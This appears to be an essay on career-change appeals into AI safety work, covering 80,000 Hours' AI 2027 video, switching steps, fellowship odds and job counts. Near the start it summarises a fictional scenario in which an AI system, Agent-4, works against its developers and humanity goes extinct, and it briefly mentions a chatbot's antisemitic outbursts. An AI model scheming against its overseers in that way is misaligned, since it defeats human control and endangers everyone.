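# Career change into AI safety work as a call to action for general audiences

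## The career-change appeal and where it came from

A career-change appeal is a request that people switch to paid work in AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Authors, video makers and podcast hosts often make the appeal at the end of works that are mostly about that risk. Their audience is usually a general one, not selected for skills, education or prior interest in AI.

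One example is *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a 34-minute video released in July 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a London non-profit that gives free career advice. The video is about AI 2027, a forecast written as a month-by-month story of the next few years by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded that non-profit, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to build the next, until its staff find evidence that one system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of ten votes six to four to keep using it, and humanity eventually goes extinct. In a second ending, the vote goes the other way and the company builds safer systems, but the committee keeps control over most of the world's resources.

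Aric Floyd, who presents the video, then turns to what viewers might do. In the audio, which 80,000 Hours replayed on its podcast, he says that the world needs better research, better policy and more accountability for AI companies. He wants capable people who watch for the moment when their abilities match what the world needs and who are "ready to jump" when it comes. He says that a community is already working on the problem but "there are not nearly enough of them yet", and that 80,000 Hours would love to help viewers who can see how they fit in. He asks less of everyone else, suggesting that they talk to friends and family, leave a comment, or pass the video on to a sceptical friend or a member of Congress. The links under the video go to reading, courses, jobs and volunteering.

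In a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours listed "causing career changes" as one of three aims for its videos, along with raising the status of certain ideas and motivating people to act. Floyd does not tell anyone in the video to quit a job, though, and a viewer could easily take the ending as an invitation to chat. The post that introduced the video, 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), recommends it to people considering a career in reducing AI risk, but also says that the broader public should now join the conversation, and ends with a link to a careers page. In *Our videos*, Floyd's pitch for the channel is that AI "is now everyone's problem". The linked career advice, however, was originally meant for a small and unusual group of people.

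### Advice for a few graduates

80,000 Hours started in Oxford in 2011, when its founders, including William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, were deciding what to do with their own careers. The name is the approximate number of hours in a career, at forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. The founders reasoned that because a career takes up so much time, choosing one matters more for the good a person does than almost any other choice. They also believed that some careers do vastly more good than others, and that ordinary careers advice seldom compares them this way. Both ideas came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

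The intended reader was young and academically successful. 80,000 Hours (2016) described its work as helping "talented graduates in their twenties". To estimate the size of this group, *Our strategic review May 2014* (80,000 Hours, 2014) started with the 1.8 million students who graduate in the United States each year, assumed that at least 30% of them care strongly about making a difference, and counted only the most high-achieving and analytically minded tenth of those. That left about 50,000 new graduates a year, roughly 3% of the total, and about 500,000 people in their twenties altogether. The target group excluded people who had not been to university.

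80,000 Hours staff deliberately chose the narrow market, planning to satisfy committed effective altruists first and possibly serve older people or people with less altruistic motives later. They also wrote that the plan might fail because information alone might not be enough to change careers, since people struggle to apply general advice to themselves or lack the motivation. At the time, 80,000 Hours could partly make up for that by coaching the most altruistic and high-achieving applicants one-to-one, but most viewers of a video seen by millions get no such coaching.

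### From specialist advice to a public request

The first recommendation to work on AI went to this early audience. In 2015, staff at 80,000 Hours judged that the effective altruist community badly lacked technical researchers in AI safety, and they published a career review, an article that assesses a line of work and who might suit it. 80,000 Hours reported that by December 2016 the article had more than 8,000 views and staff had identified 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject, worried about risks to humanity's survival, wanted to enter the field, and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. Staff found a machine-learning researcher to mentor them. One of the 46 had since taken a job at a leading AI company and another at a research centre in Cambridge.

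Career changes still rarely led to work on AI. Of the 32 career changes that staff rated most valuable in 2015 and 2016, 16 led to jobs in effective altruist organisations and two to AI safety research.

Todd remembers the period as a "mini call to action". In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he traces it to three events close together: the founding of OpenAI, the publication of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. He says people who took the advice then are now often very senior in non-profits, safety teams and governments, and he almost wishes he had followed it more himself. This is a fair argument for making the appeal early and plainly, but it relies on the memory of someone who helped give the advice, and he doesn't say how many people tried to follow it without success.

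80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it continued to cover many others, including pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. Its newsletter grew from 88,000 subscribers in late 2016 to more than 560,000 at the end of 2024. Much of the audience growth came from advertising. According to its own review, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsorship of YouTube creators over the two and a half years to mid-2025. It then cut spending on both, even though it was reaching hundreds of millions of people, because an internal analysis suggested that the adverts were not bringing in "particularly promising users" cheaply enough. It moved towards making its own material, starting with video.

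The decisive change came in early 2025, when 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organization would put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of thinking work that people do. It argued that people can still influence how AGI arrives because governments have not yet settled the laws and norms, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum (80,000 Hours, 2025) added that AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most 80,000 Hours staff would have predicted five years earlier. The staff called the decision a bet and said they still did not think that everyone who wants to do the most good with a career should work on AI.

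Some forum readers objected. A commenter named Rocky wrote that the old 80,000 Hours "could meet people where they were" and help them find a useful path without first converting them to one view of the world. Rocky would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. The staff member who replied conceded that a tighter focus might lose some of the traditional audience, but argued that without it 80,000 Hours would miss new audiences and fail to tell people honestly what it believed. The point about honesty is hard to dismiss, because an organisation that thinks AI is the most urgent problem in the world can hardly be blamed for saying so to every audience. That doesn't settle whether it should ask all of them for the same thing.

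80,000 Hours used video to bring its new focus to people who had never heard of the organisation. It decided on the video programme in mid-2024, after some of its shorter videos did well, and Chana Messinger took charge in February 2025. The channel, AI in Context, launched on 9 July 2025 with the AI 2027 video, which drew millions of views within weeks. The team told a story instead of arguing directly so that people with no reason to trust 80,000 Hours would still want to watch. Later videos covered the antisemitic outbursts of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

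The career guide reached the general market after the videos. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 announced a new edition with Penguin Random House, due in ordinary bookshops in late May 2026, with two added chapters on AI. One covers AI's effect on the job market, and the other makes the case that AI is the most pressing issue facing society. Todd, who wrote the book, says that his recommendations on AI take up a fairly small part of it and that the rest should help readers with other interests. Career advice also suits the book's audience better than the video's, because people who buy a careers guide have asked for it. Viewers who click on a story about the end of the world have not, and some may be retired or only fifteen.

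### The audience now

80,000 Hours officially targets a wider audience than it did in 2014, though still far from everyone. Its May 2026 strategy names English-speaking students and professionals around the world, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and open to thinking about large problems impartially. The main reason is that staff think a few people account for a large share of all the good done in the most important fields, so finding those people is very valuable. Staff also think that younger people are more willing to change course, while older people can often contribute sooner.

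A footnote to the strategy explains that the staff do not worry much about reaching others as well, because one more website visitor or video viewer costs 80,000 Hours almost nothing. This is surely right about the organisation's own budget, but it leaves out possible harm to the viewer, who may come away frightened and unable to do what was asked of her, and to the cause, if she concludes that the problem is for other people to solve. The argument over career-change appeals is mostly about whether these harms exist and how large they are.

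80,000 Hours acknowledges the mismatch on its homepage, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, where the staff write that they mainly have in mind people "who have the security to change paths". They refer others to separate advice on advocacy, political engagement and donations, but a viewer who follows the jobs link under a video may never see it.

Other people and groups also make the appeal or help those who respond to it. Robert Miles, a British video maker who has explained AI safety on YouTube for years, featured Messinger in one of his videos. BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety, a common next step for people who are curious but not ready to apply for a job. Lens Academy also teaches the subject online to newcomers.

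### Three kinds of doubt

A 45-year-old nurse might watch the AI 2027 video to the end and believe it. She is at the upper edge of the official age range, she has never written code, and other people depend on her salary. Whether she then acts depends partly on what she thinks action could achieve, which psychologists divide into separate beliefs.

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that she can carry out a given action. The nurse may look through the job listings, find nothing that resembles her experience, and decide that no AI safety organisation would hire her. Floyd's remark that the people in the field are among the "coolest, smartest people I know" could attract her, or could strengthen her belief that she does not belong. Self-efficacy is specific to each action. She may be certain that she could telephone her member of Congress and equally certain that she could never get a job in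 AI policy, so it makes little sense to ask whether a video leaves her feeling capable without naming the action.

Response efficacy is the belief that taking the action would reduce the threat. Suppose a friend persuades the nurse that a policy institute would hire her to manage its staff and office. She may still doubt that working there would affect what a handful of companies build. She has some reason to, since she has just heard in the video that a law in one state, or even one country, would not be enough. A list of jobs open to people like her would answer her doubt about being hired, but not her doubt about whether the work would make a difference.

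Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can reduce the threat by acting together. The nurse may think that she has nothing to offer but trust that the researchers and officials already at work will succeed. She could then go back to her shift relieved, with no intention of doing anything. She could also become more willing to give money or sign a petition, because a group with a chance of winning is worth supporting. Her response may depend largely on whether she counts herself as part of the group, thinking "we can get this fixed" rather than "the experts can fix this."

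### What a communicator has to find out

Anyone deciding whether to make a public career-change appeal, or judging someone else's, needs to know three things. The first is what steps, time and money it takes to get from watching a video to starting a job. The second is how many openings there are and how many people already compete for them, since an appeal can persuade more people than there are jobs for. The third is how many viewers and readers do change careers, and how many of them would have done so anyway.

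Those figures cover only the few people who act on the appeal. Most do not, so communicators also need to know what it tells people without technical skills and whether it leaves its audience more or less convinced that they can help. They need those answers before they can decide what to ask for, and how to word it, when a machine-learning student and the nurse are watching the same video.

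## What the appeal asks a person to do

A viewer who clicks the jobs link under the AI 2027 video still has most of the work to do. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd described a "standard playbook" people have used to move into AI safety quickly. They read about the field and take a course, then decide which broad type of role might suit them. They talk to as many people as they can at the organisations they would like to join, and apply for every job and fellowship (a paid, time-limited training placement) they can find. If they have time left, they make something to show employers.

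Todd recommends a fuller, three-month version of this by Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours. Beard has talked to hundreds of people who want to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks people from many backgrounds can switch within three months if they are "efficient and driven". He says almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed his steps. He doesn't say how many others followed them and didn't find work, so we can't tell how often the steps succeed.

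### Reading, and choosing a type of role

The reading costs almost nothing. Todd suggests 11 essential readings listed on the 80,000 Hours website, followed by a free course from BlueDot Impact. Beard estimates that the basic reading takes a couple of dozen hours and suggests doing half an hour a day, over coffee or on the way to work. At that rate it takes about seven weeks, more than half of his three months. Anyone can do it anywhere, without a technical background.

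The standard he sets is harder to meet than the hours suggest. He wants newcomers to be able to talk with someone at an AI safety conference for half an hour and come across as understanding the main problems and a few possible solutions. He also wants them to have an opinion on how fast AI will advance and which organisations have a sensible plan. He says most employers in the field look for this, even when they are not hiring researchers, because they want colleagues who share their mission. A capable bookkeeper might therefore lose a job to someone who can say more about AI. Some people struggle at this stage because there is so much material. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, a late-career job seeker recalls being "quickly overwhelmed by the sheer volume" of things to read, hear and watch.

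Prior skill starts to matter when people choose a role. Todd divides the possibilities into operations, communications and policy, technical research, and specialist work for people such as lawyers and economists. Beard tells people to first try something small over a weekend or a few evenings, such as writing about a think tank's report or starting a free technical course. Proper training takes much longer. *Programs Directory*, a personal guide to training programs, describes ARENA, a course of about five weeks in London that trains people with some Python to be research engineers. ARENA pays for travel, lodging and meals, but participants still need about five weeks away from their jobs.

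Part-time programmes can be just as hard to fit in. Deco, who was changing careers, applied to SPAR, a research programme that takes 10 to 30 hours a week for three months. Deco then had second thoughts, partly because the programme would have left less time to explore other subjects. Other people struggle to choose a focus. In the discussion under *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, an essay by a recent graduate, one reader felt too overwhelmed to have a preference. Another spent a long time comparing possible disasters before realising that failing to specialise was doing real damage.

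### Meeting people, applying and showing work

Todd wants newcomers to ask people in the field how someone with their skills might help, and how best to spend the next three months preparing for a particular job. This is free by email or video call. But Beard also recommends visiting or moving to San Francisco, London or Washington, because he thinks half an hour with the right person can teach more than a month of private study. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says that remote work is common, but that people learn more in a hub and are more likely to find a job through someone they know than on a job board. The late-career job seeker went to conferences in Toronto, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area and talked to everyone there who worked in operations. Someone with small children or no paid leave may be unable to travel or move, although Beard says that plenty of people get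 jobs without any connections.

Neither Todd's playbook nor Beard's guide covers citizenship. Government posts are often open only to citizens, and other employers may be unable or unwilling to sponsor a visa. A reader of *Stop Applying And Get To Work* asked employers to say whether they would consider applicants without the right visa or residency. A video reaches people worldwide, and some could finish the reading and the course before learning that they cannot take most of the jobs.

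Applying takes the most time. Beard suggests putting about a quarter of the effort into dream jobs, half into the most suitable ones, and the rest into safer jobs outside AI safety that would build useful skills. One mathematics and computer science graduate spent 35 to 40 hours applying to MATS, a research fellowship, and wrote about 4,500 words of answers, most of it within a week. The graduate won a place for autumn 2026, but eight of the nine research groups they applied to rejected them.

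*Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* records the late-career job seeker's search. In 2024, they considered nearly 120 openings and submitted 24 applications. In the first four months of 2025, they considered another 73 openings, submitted 27 applications, had eight interviews with five organisations, and completed seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510. They eventually got a job. Most people who give up probably do so while applying for jobs, since there are many applicants for each place, but there are too few accounts to show how many.

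Building a portfolio, the last step, takes evenings and weekends. Beard bases his advice on a survey of employers that 80,000 Hours ran in 2025. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes the respondents as 38 people running top organisations in the field. They advised putting work where employers can see it. In a separate comment, though, Beard warns people who want to work for legislators or think tanks to be careful about how they present themselves online. He also admits that a side project may not be enough for someone with little relevant experience, who might first need a year in another job. When a forum user objected that building a reputation could take an "inordinately long time", his colleague Sudhanshu Kasewa pointed to the three-month guide but agreed that it can take time.

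Much of this advice depends on a person's savings. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is addressed only to people with a sufficient financial safety net, which one commenter defines as at least six months' more money than they expect to use, and preferably a year's. Another has seen people pressured to quit jobs or degrees when quitting would have put their whole family in financial trouble. Several recommend keeping a paid job and finding perhaps four to eight hours a week for AI safety, which is far more realistic for most viewers but makes a three-month switch very unlikely.

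### How soon to aim for

The sequence also depends on how much time there is. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd describes three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, which speeds up further progress, and AGI arrives around 2028 to 2030. In the second, this happens more slowly because of bottlenecks such as the supply of computing power, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing gains or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

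One argument is that everyone should plan for the fastest scenario for AI progress because it is the most dangerous. The world would be least prepared for it, and fewer people would be working on the problem, so each person's work would matter more. If that scenario does not happen, Todd says, people can usually find something else to do. The opposing argument is that many people cannot do much that soon. A student who has just started college might not graduate by 2029, and someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

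Todd suggests a compromise, which is to aim for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. A person's ability to help rises over time while the value of each person's help falls, and he says the best year is where the two curves cross. This is slightly imprecise, because if impact is ability multiplied by the value of help, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it increases that product. As an invented example, say the value of help falls by a third each year. A student whose ability doubles in that year would have 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33 times, the impact by waiting, and should keep preparing. A senior official whose ability grows by 5% would have only 0.7 times the impact, and should act now.

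Todd thinks younger people should generally lean towards the middle scenario and established professionals can concentrate on the fastest. I think this is sensible up to a point, but it fits poorly with the video, which presents the fastest scenario to an audience that includes many students. It also offers little guidance for someone like the nurse, who is established in her own profession but a beginner in this one. The assurance that people can change plans later is much less convincing for anyone who has given up a salary or a degree.

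### Whether a couple of months is enough

Todd says it is "very possible" to get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He later adds that it isn't easy and that many of the jobs are very competitive, but a listener could easily remember only the first claim.

Some people do move that fast. The MATS applicant got in over a single summer with no machine learning on their résumé, but they had three research papers and a software internship at a large company, and the position was a fellowship rather than a permanent job. Some of Beard's advisees have told him they had nothing to offer and then found work in AI safety a few months later.

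The other accounts describe slower moves. The late-career job seeker searched for at least 16 months, looking at the operations work that Todd says is in demand. The graduate behind *Stop Applying And Get To Work* began a full-time career change in March 2025, spent about seven months mainly on applications, and became so discouraged that they now urge others to volunteer for existing projects instead. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of training and job hunting. *Career lessons from twelve years of jumping around* is by someone who left Microsoft and started a three-month AI policy fellowship about a year later, but they spent much of that year on art and climate projects, so it is weak evidence of how long the move had to take.

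BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. Even if every one of those roles is a real job in AI safety, most graduates take longer than six months to get one or never do. The time needed also depends on seniority. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the ideal policy lead as someone who has worked directly with government and has a strong network there, and the ideal communications lead as someone with a record of good work and a matching public profile. People who already have this background might well switch in two months, but building it takes longer.

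All of these people chose to write about their experience, so they may not be typical, and people who gave up early are the least likely to have written anything. Still, Todd's claim describes what can happen better than what a viewer should expect. A communicator who repeats it should probably say "a few months if you already have the skills, and often a year or more".

### Whether a job at an AI company counts

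Some of the jobs 80,000 Hours has advertised are at the companies the video warns about. People in AI safety disagree about whether taking such a job reduces the danger or adds to it.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives a divided answer. The organization's staff think some of these jobs are among the best available, particularly in safety research, security, and writing the rules for when a company may release a system. People inside a company can study the most advanced models, with more computing power and closer contact with decision-makers. They may also influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its AI development to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones within about a year.

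But most jobs at these companies mainly help them build powerful AI faster, and 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid those jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. The warning includes jobs in communications, human resources and operations, which matters for a general audience because people without technical skills are most likely to get those jobs. An office manager at a research charity would count as doing AI safety work, but on this view the same person at an AI company probably would not.

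Critics also object to the safety jobs at AI companies. Safety research can make a product more useful. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them easier to control but also much easier to sell. The critics think most safety work inside the companies helps them continue developing AI or gives them an excuse to. They also argue that anyone good enough to get one of these jobs could do good research elsewhere. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that there are good reasons for outsiders to test companies' models for dangerous abilities, as the independent organisations METR and Apollo Research do. It also warns that people who join different companies, each hoping theirs is the one responsible company, cannot all be right.

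80,000 Hours rejects the common defence that somebody else would take the job anyway. It argues that a company usually makes an offer to the person it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, a better employee does more harm. Its staff also worry that high pay makes it hard to leave and that colleagues can gradually talk a person out of her concerns. They recommend these jobs only to people who understand the risks very well and are financially and psychologically ready to quit. A newcomer three months into the subject will seldom understand the risks that well.

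The job listings may not help her much. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that 80,000 Hours' job board made Anthropic and OpenAI look more careful than they had been by describing posts as "handpicked" to tackle pressing problems and stressing safety in its company descriptions. 80,000 Hours also discloses a possible conflict of interest, since Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. It last substantially updated its advice in August 2024, before the events that have made the argument much sharper.

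In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to consider whether to continue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two of Anthropic's safety leads publicly backed some of Coxon's claims. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

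Both men were still working there. They and Coxon seem to agree about how bad things are, and to disagree mostly about whether insiders can change what a company does. There is evidence for both views. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training partly in response to such concerns. But OpenAI then began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Thoughtful people also continue to join these companies. Joe Carlsmith, for example, went to Anthropic after years of studying the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, a large funder.

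Communicators don't have to settle this dispute, but they should know that an appeal to "work in AI safety" leaves viewers to settle it themselves. A communicator who thinks the companies should stop altogether could end up sending them recruits.

### The engineer and the nurse

Suppose a 30-year-old software engineer with no children and enough savings to live on for a year watches the video. He finishes the reading in the evenings over a few weeks, takes the BlueDot course, and decides on technical research because he already writes Python. ARENA would suit him, and if he doesn't get a place he can work through its published curriculum at home.

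He then has to decide whether to quit. If training and job hunting take a year, and he wants the extra six to twelve months of savings that the commenter recommended, he needs enough for 18 months to two years. He has only twelve months' worth. It would be wiser to keep his job, apply for fellowships in the evenings, and leave only when he has an offer. His first offer may come from an AI company, at a higher salary than any charity could pay, and he would then have to decide what he thinks about the dispute above. If he gets no offer, he will have lost many evenings, but he will know more about machine learning and still have a career in software.

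The nurse can do the reading too. The course is free, and she can finish it in a couple of months by reading for half an hour after each shift. If she has organised rotas and managed staff on a ward, operations is the obvious choice. She can arrange video calls with people who do that work, though attending a weekend conference in another city would mean paying for travel and a hotel, and perhaps missing two shifts.

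Applying is much harder for her than for the engineer. Beard says that there are fewer fellowships for generalists and tells them to apply directly for full-time operations jobs, so she may have no paid way to try the field before committing to it. At the late-career job seeker's pace in early 2025, she would send almost seven applications a month and do unpredictable work tests, all while working shifts, because she cannot stop earning to make time. An offer may require a move that her family can't make, or replace her permanent post with a fixed-term one. She would not be wrong to stop here, given these obstacles.

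Todd suggests that people in the nurse's position could spend a year or two learning useful skills in another job, or help from the job they already have. They could also give money, explain the problem to others, and build political support for a pause in AI development. The nurse could start on some of these this week without giving up any income.

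## How many openings there are and how many people compete for them

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that AI safety has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, fewer than many large hospitals employ. About 600 do technical research, and 500 do other work such as governance, policy and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 300 did technical work.

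Stephen McAleese found 70 technical AI safety organisations and nearly 50 non-technical ones. He looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess" at how many people there work on safety. At AI companies he counted only technical teams that work on safety full-time, which gave him 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. A reader thought DeepMind's team alone had more than 40.

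McAleese's count of 600 technical workers probably missed a lot of people. One commenter noticed that he had consistently raised his figures for past years, as if he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and suggested that he was still undercounting by 50 to 100%. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical workers. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations, but that his new model also inflates the early years because it assumes each organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. His lists also leave out academics who work on safety without calling it that. However, they include a few research centres that mostly study other questions about AI, which makes the count too high in those cases.

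The jump from 400 to 1,100 therefore reflects both real growth and a more thorough search. McAleese also fitted growth rates to his data, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. At these rates, which are also rough, the total would reach about 1,375 in September 2026, roughly 275 more than a year earlier. If he missed half the field, the increase would be about 550. People leaving their jobs also creates openings, but there is no good count of those.

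There isn't a reliable count for 2026 either. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed everything she could find about hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years, and listed an up-to-date headcount among the things somebody should publish.

### One fellowship, stage by stage

The most detailed figures on competition come from MATS, the fellowship that the mathematics graduate spent 35 to 40 hours applying to. Fellows spend about ten weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered them $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget, so it is one of the few ways to try the work without living on savings.

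The figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis published online in May 2026. It uses MATS's own application records and recommends changes to MATS's autumn selection, so it almost certainly came from MATS staff or someone working for them. It covers five cohorts in 31 short studies, and the written commentary doesn't always match the counts in the tables, which are more reliable. According to one passage, applicants in theory and computing infrastructure passed most stages at higher rates than those in empirical research, but the counts show that both groups were less likely than empirical applicants to get an offer.

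For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 40% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Made at least one research group's ranking | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The other 63 people in the rankings went on a waiting list. Overall, 5.7% of applicants received an offer.

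At the first stage, a language model removed only applicants who clearly fell short. Most of the cuts came at the second stage, which eliminated 1,187 people after a language model scored each application against written criteria. The remaining applicants chose which mentors to apply to, and each mentor's group reviewed its own applicants and ranked the ones it wanted.

The second-stage scoring put career changers without research experience at a disadvantage. In empirical research, by far the most popular track, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35%, and soft skills 15%. Software engineering was 30% of the technical part, or about a tenth of the total score. MATS also cut the research score by up to 40% for people whose experience was not closely related to the projects they wanted to join. Even if the engineer was an excellent programmer, he could be rejected at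 this stage if he had never done research.

Policy was harder to get into than empirical research. In the policy and strategy track, 17 of 445 applicants got offers (3.8%), compared with 107 of 1,683 in the empirical track (6.4%). These groups overlap because applicants could choose more than one track.

MATS was once much easier to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The odds seem to have got a little worse in 2026, when it accepted 5.7% of completed applications. The 4.3% for 2025 includes everyone who started the process, so the fairer comparison is probably with the rate among people who completed every stage that year, which was about 7%.

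MATS has added places, but applications have grown faster. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the number of fellows rose by about a fifth. Over the same year, completed applications rose by about half, from 1,454 to 2,210, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. MATS has since moved to three programmes a year, which should ease the competition.

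### More fellows than new jobs

Other fellowships can be even harder to get into. Żurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though she had not yet published the data. Staff at Pivotal, another research fellowship, write in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that acceptance rates are commonly 1 to 5%, and estimate their own at 3.5%.

These rates count applications, and one person can send many. Suppose someone applies to ten fellowships with a 3% chance at each. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one offer would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. But an application that is weak at one fellowship is usually weak at the others, so a typical applicant's chance is lower than 26%, while a strong applicant's could be much higher. Pivotal's staff, who have an interest in attracting applicants, also point out that some people's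 chances are better than the average, and say that the low average puts these people off.

Finding a job after a research fellowship may be harder than getting the fellowship. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If the field adds between 275 and 550 jobs a year, there will be roughly four to nine fellows for each new job. The true ratio is probably lower, because some people do more than one fellowship, some return to their degrees, and some replace people who leave. But experienced professionals and several hundred graduates of policy fellowships are also looking for work in the field.

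This is hard to reconcile with what fellowships report about their alumni. MATS has said that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of everyone finishing a fellowship in 2026 did so, at least 1,600 people would enter the field in one year, more than McAleese's estimate of the whole field in 2025. Probably, to some extent, the field is bigger than he thought, Żurek's total counts people more than once, and most fellowships place a smaller share of their people than MATS does. Żurek doubts that the rate across all fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. The MATS alumni behind the 80% figure also had fewer competitors when they were looking for work.

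### Why employers still report shortages

Employers nevertheless say they can't find the people they need. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and many described the same problem. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse. There are too few senior researchers, so an organisation with plenty of money may still be unable to take on more beginners. It therefore looks for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start.

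Employers in this position need to avoid bad hires, so they rely heavily on the word of trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Among references for MATS applicants, those from AI safety organisations best predicted whether an applicant was selected. Someone who discovered the subject through a video is unlikely to have such a reference. The need for references also helps explain why people compete so hard for fellowships. In an alumni survey by MATS, 32 people said the programme had improved their research skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs, and 21 said it had given them a reference from a mentor. The survey was voluntary and most respondents were successful alumni, but they are the people who can say what helped them get hired.

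The shortages differ by type of work. Żurek says technical research trains plenty of young researchers but is especially short of people to manage them. These managers don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves. AI security has few training programmes, although nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills. Żurek warns that this demand could change because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a recent Anthropic model.

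In policy, employers seem to want people who understand both the technology and government, or who have long political experience. Many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require a security clearance or a particular degree. Żurek is least sure about policy, because the most comprehensive public account she found of what governance employers want dates from 2023.

The mismatch is clearest in generalist jobs, such as operations and running training programmes. Many openings attract hundreds of applicants, but Żurek has heard that almost none meet the employer's expectations. Finance and legal staff can often come from outside the field, but people who run programmes or manage talent usually need to know the field already, and few fellowships teach it to generalists. In *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a rejected applicant sorts programmes by subject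 and level. At the most advanced level, the list has seven fellowships for technical researchers but only start-up incubators and "real jobs" for generalists.

Żurek says employers filling senior operations jobs want people with both experience and commitment to the cause, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who lack the commitment. This is one of the best arguments for a public appeal. A hospital operations director who was convinced by the AI 2027 video might have both, and university groups would be unlikely to meet her.

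A similar argument applies to fieldbuilders, the people who recruit and train others for the field. Żurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced candidates existed outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, she explained that such people exist but are hard to find, because no obvious group brings them together and their job titles seldom mention fieldbuilding. A second reader still disagreed, writing that environmental, labour, religious and social justice movements have decades of experience in this kind of work and tens of thousands of people doing it, many in networks that are easy to find on LinkedIn, so AI safety organisations may be looking in the wrong places. A video that millions watch is one way to reach these experienced people, but it will also reach many more who will join the hundreds of unsuccessful applicants.

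Shortages of people in some roles limit hiring in others. Only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They say they miss good opportunities because they don't have time to assess them, which means fewer new organisations and fewer jobs. One grantmaker got his job straight out of graduate school, although most advice treats grantmaking as something to do after years in a field. There may also be too few founders and leaders, but Żurek found only anecdotes about this.

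She had worked in AI safety for only four months when she published the review, and much of her material came from MATS and one large funder, Coefficient Giving. Her account fits the interviews well, but they were among her sources, so they don't independently confirm it.

### Whether AI is reducing the need for juniors

Juniors may also have to compete with AI. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the coding and routine experiments. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice bad code and can tell the system what to fix. Junior engineers often accept bad code, which someone has to rewrite later.

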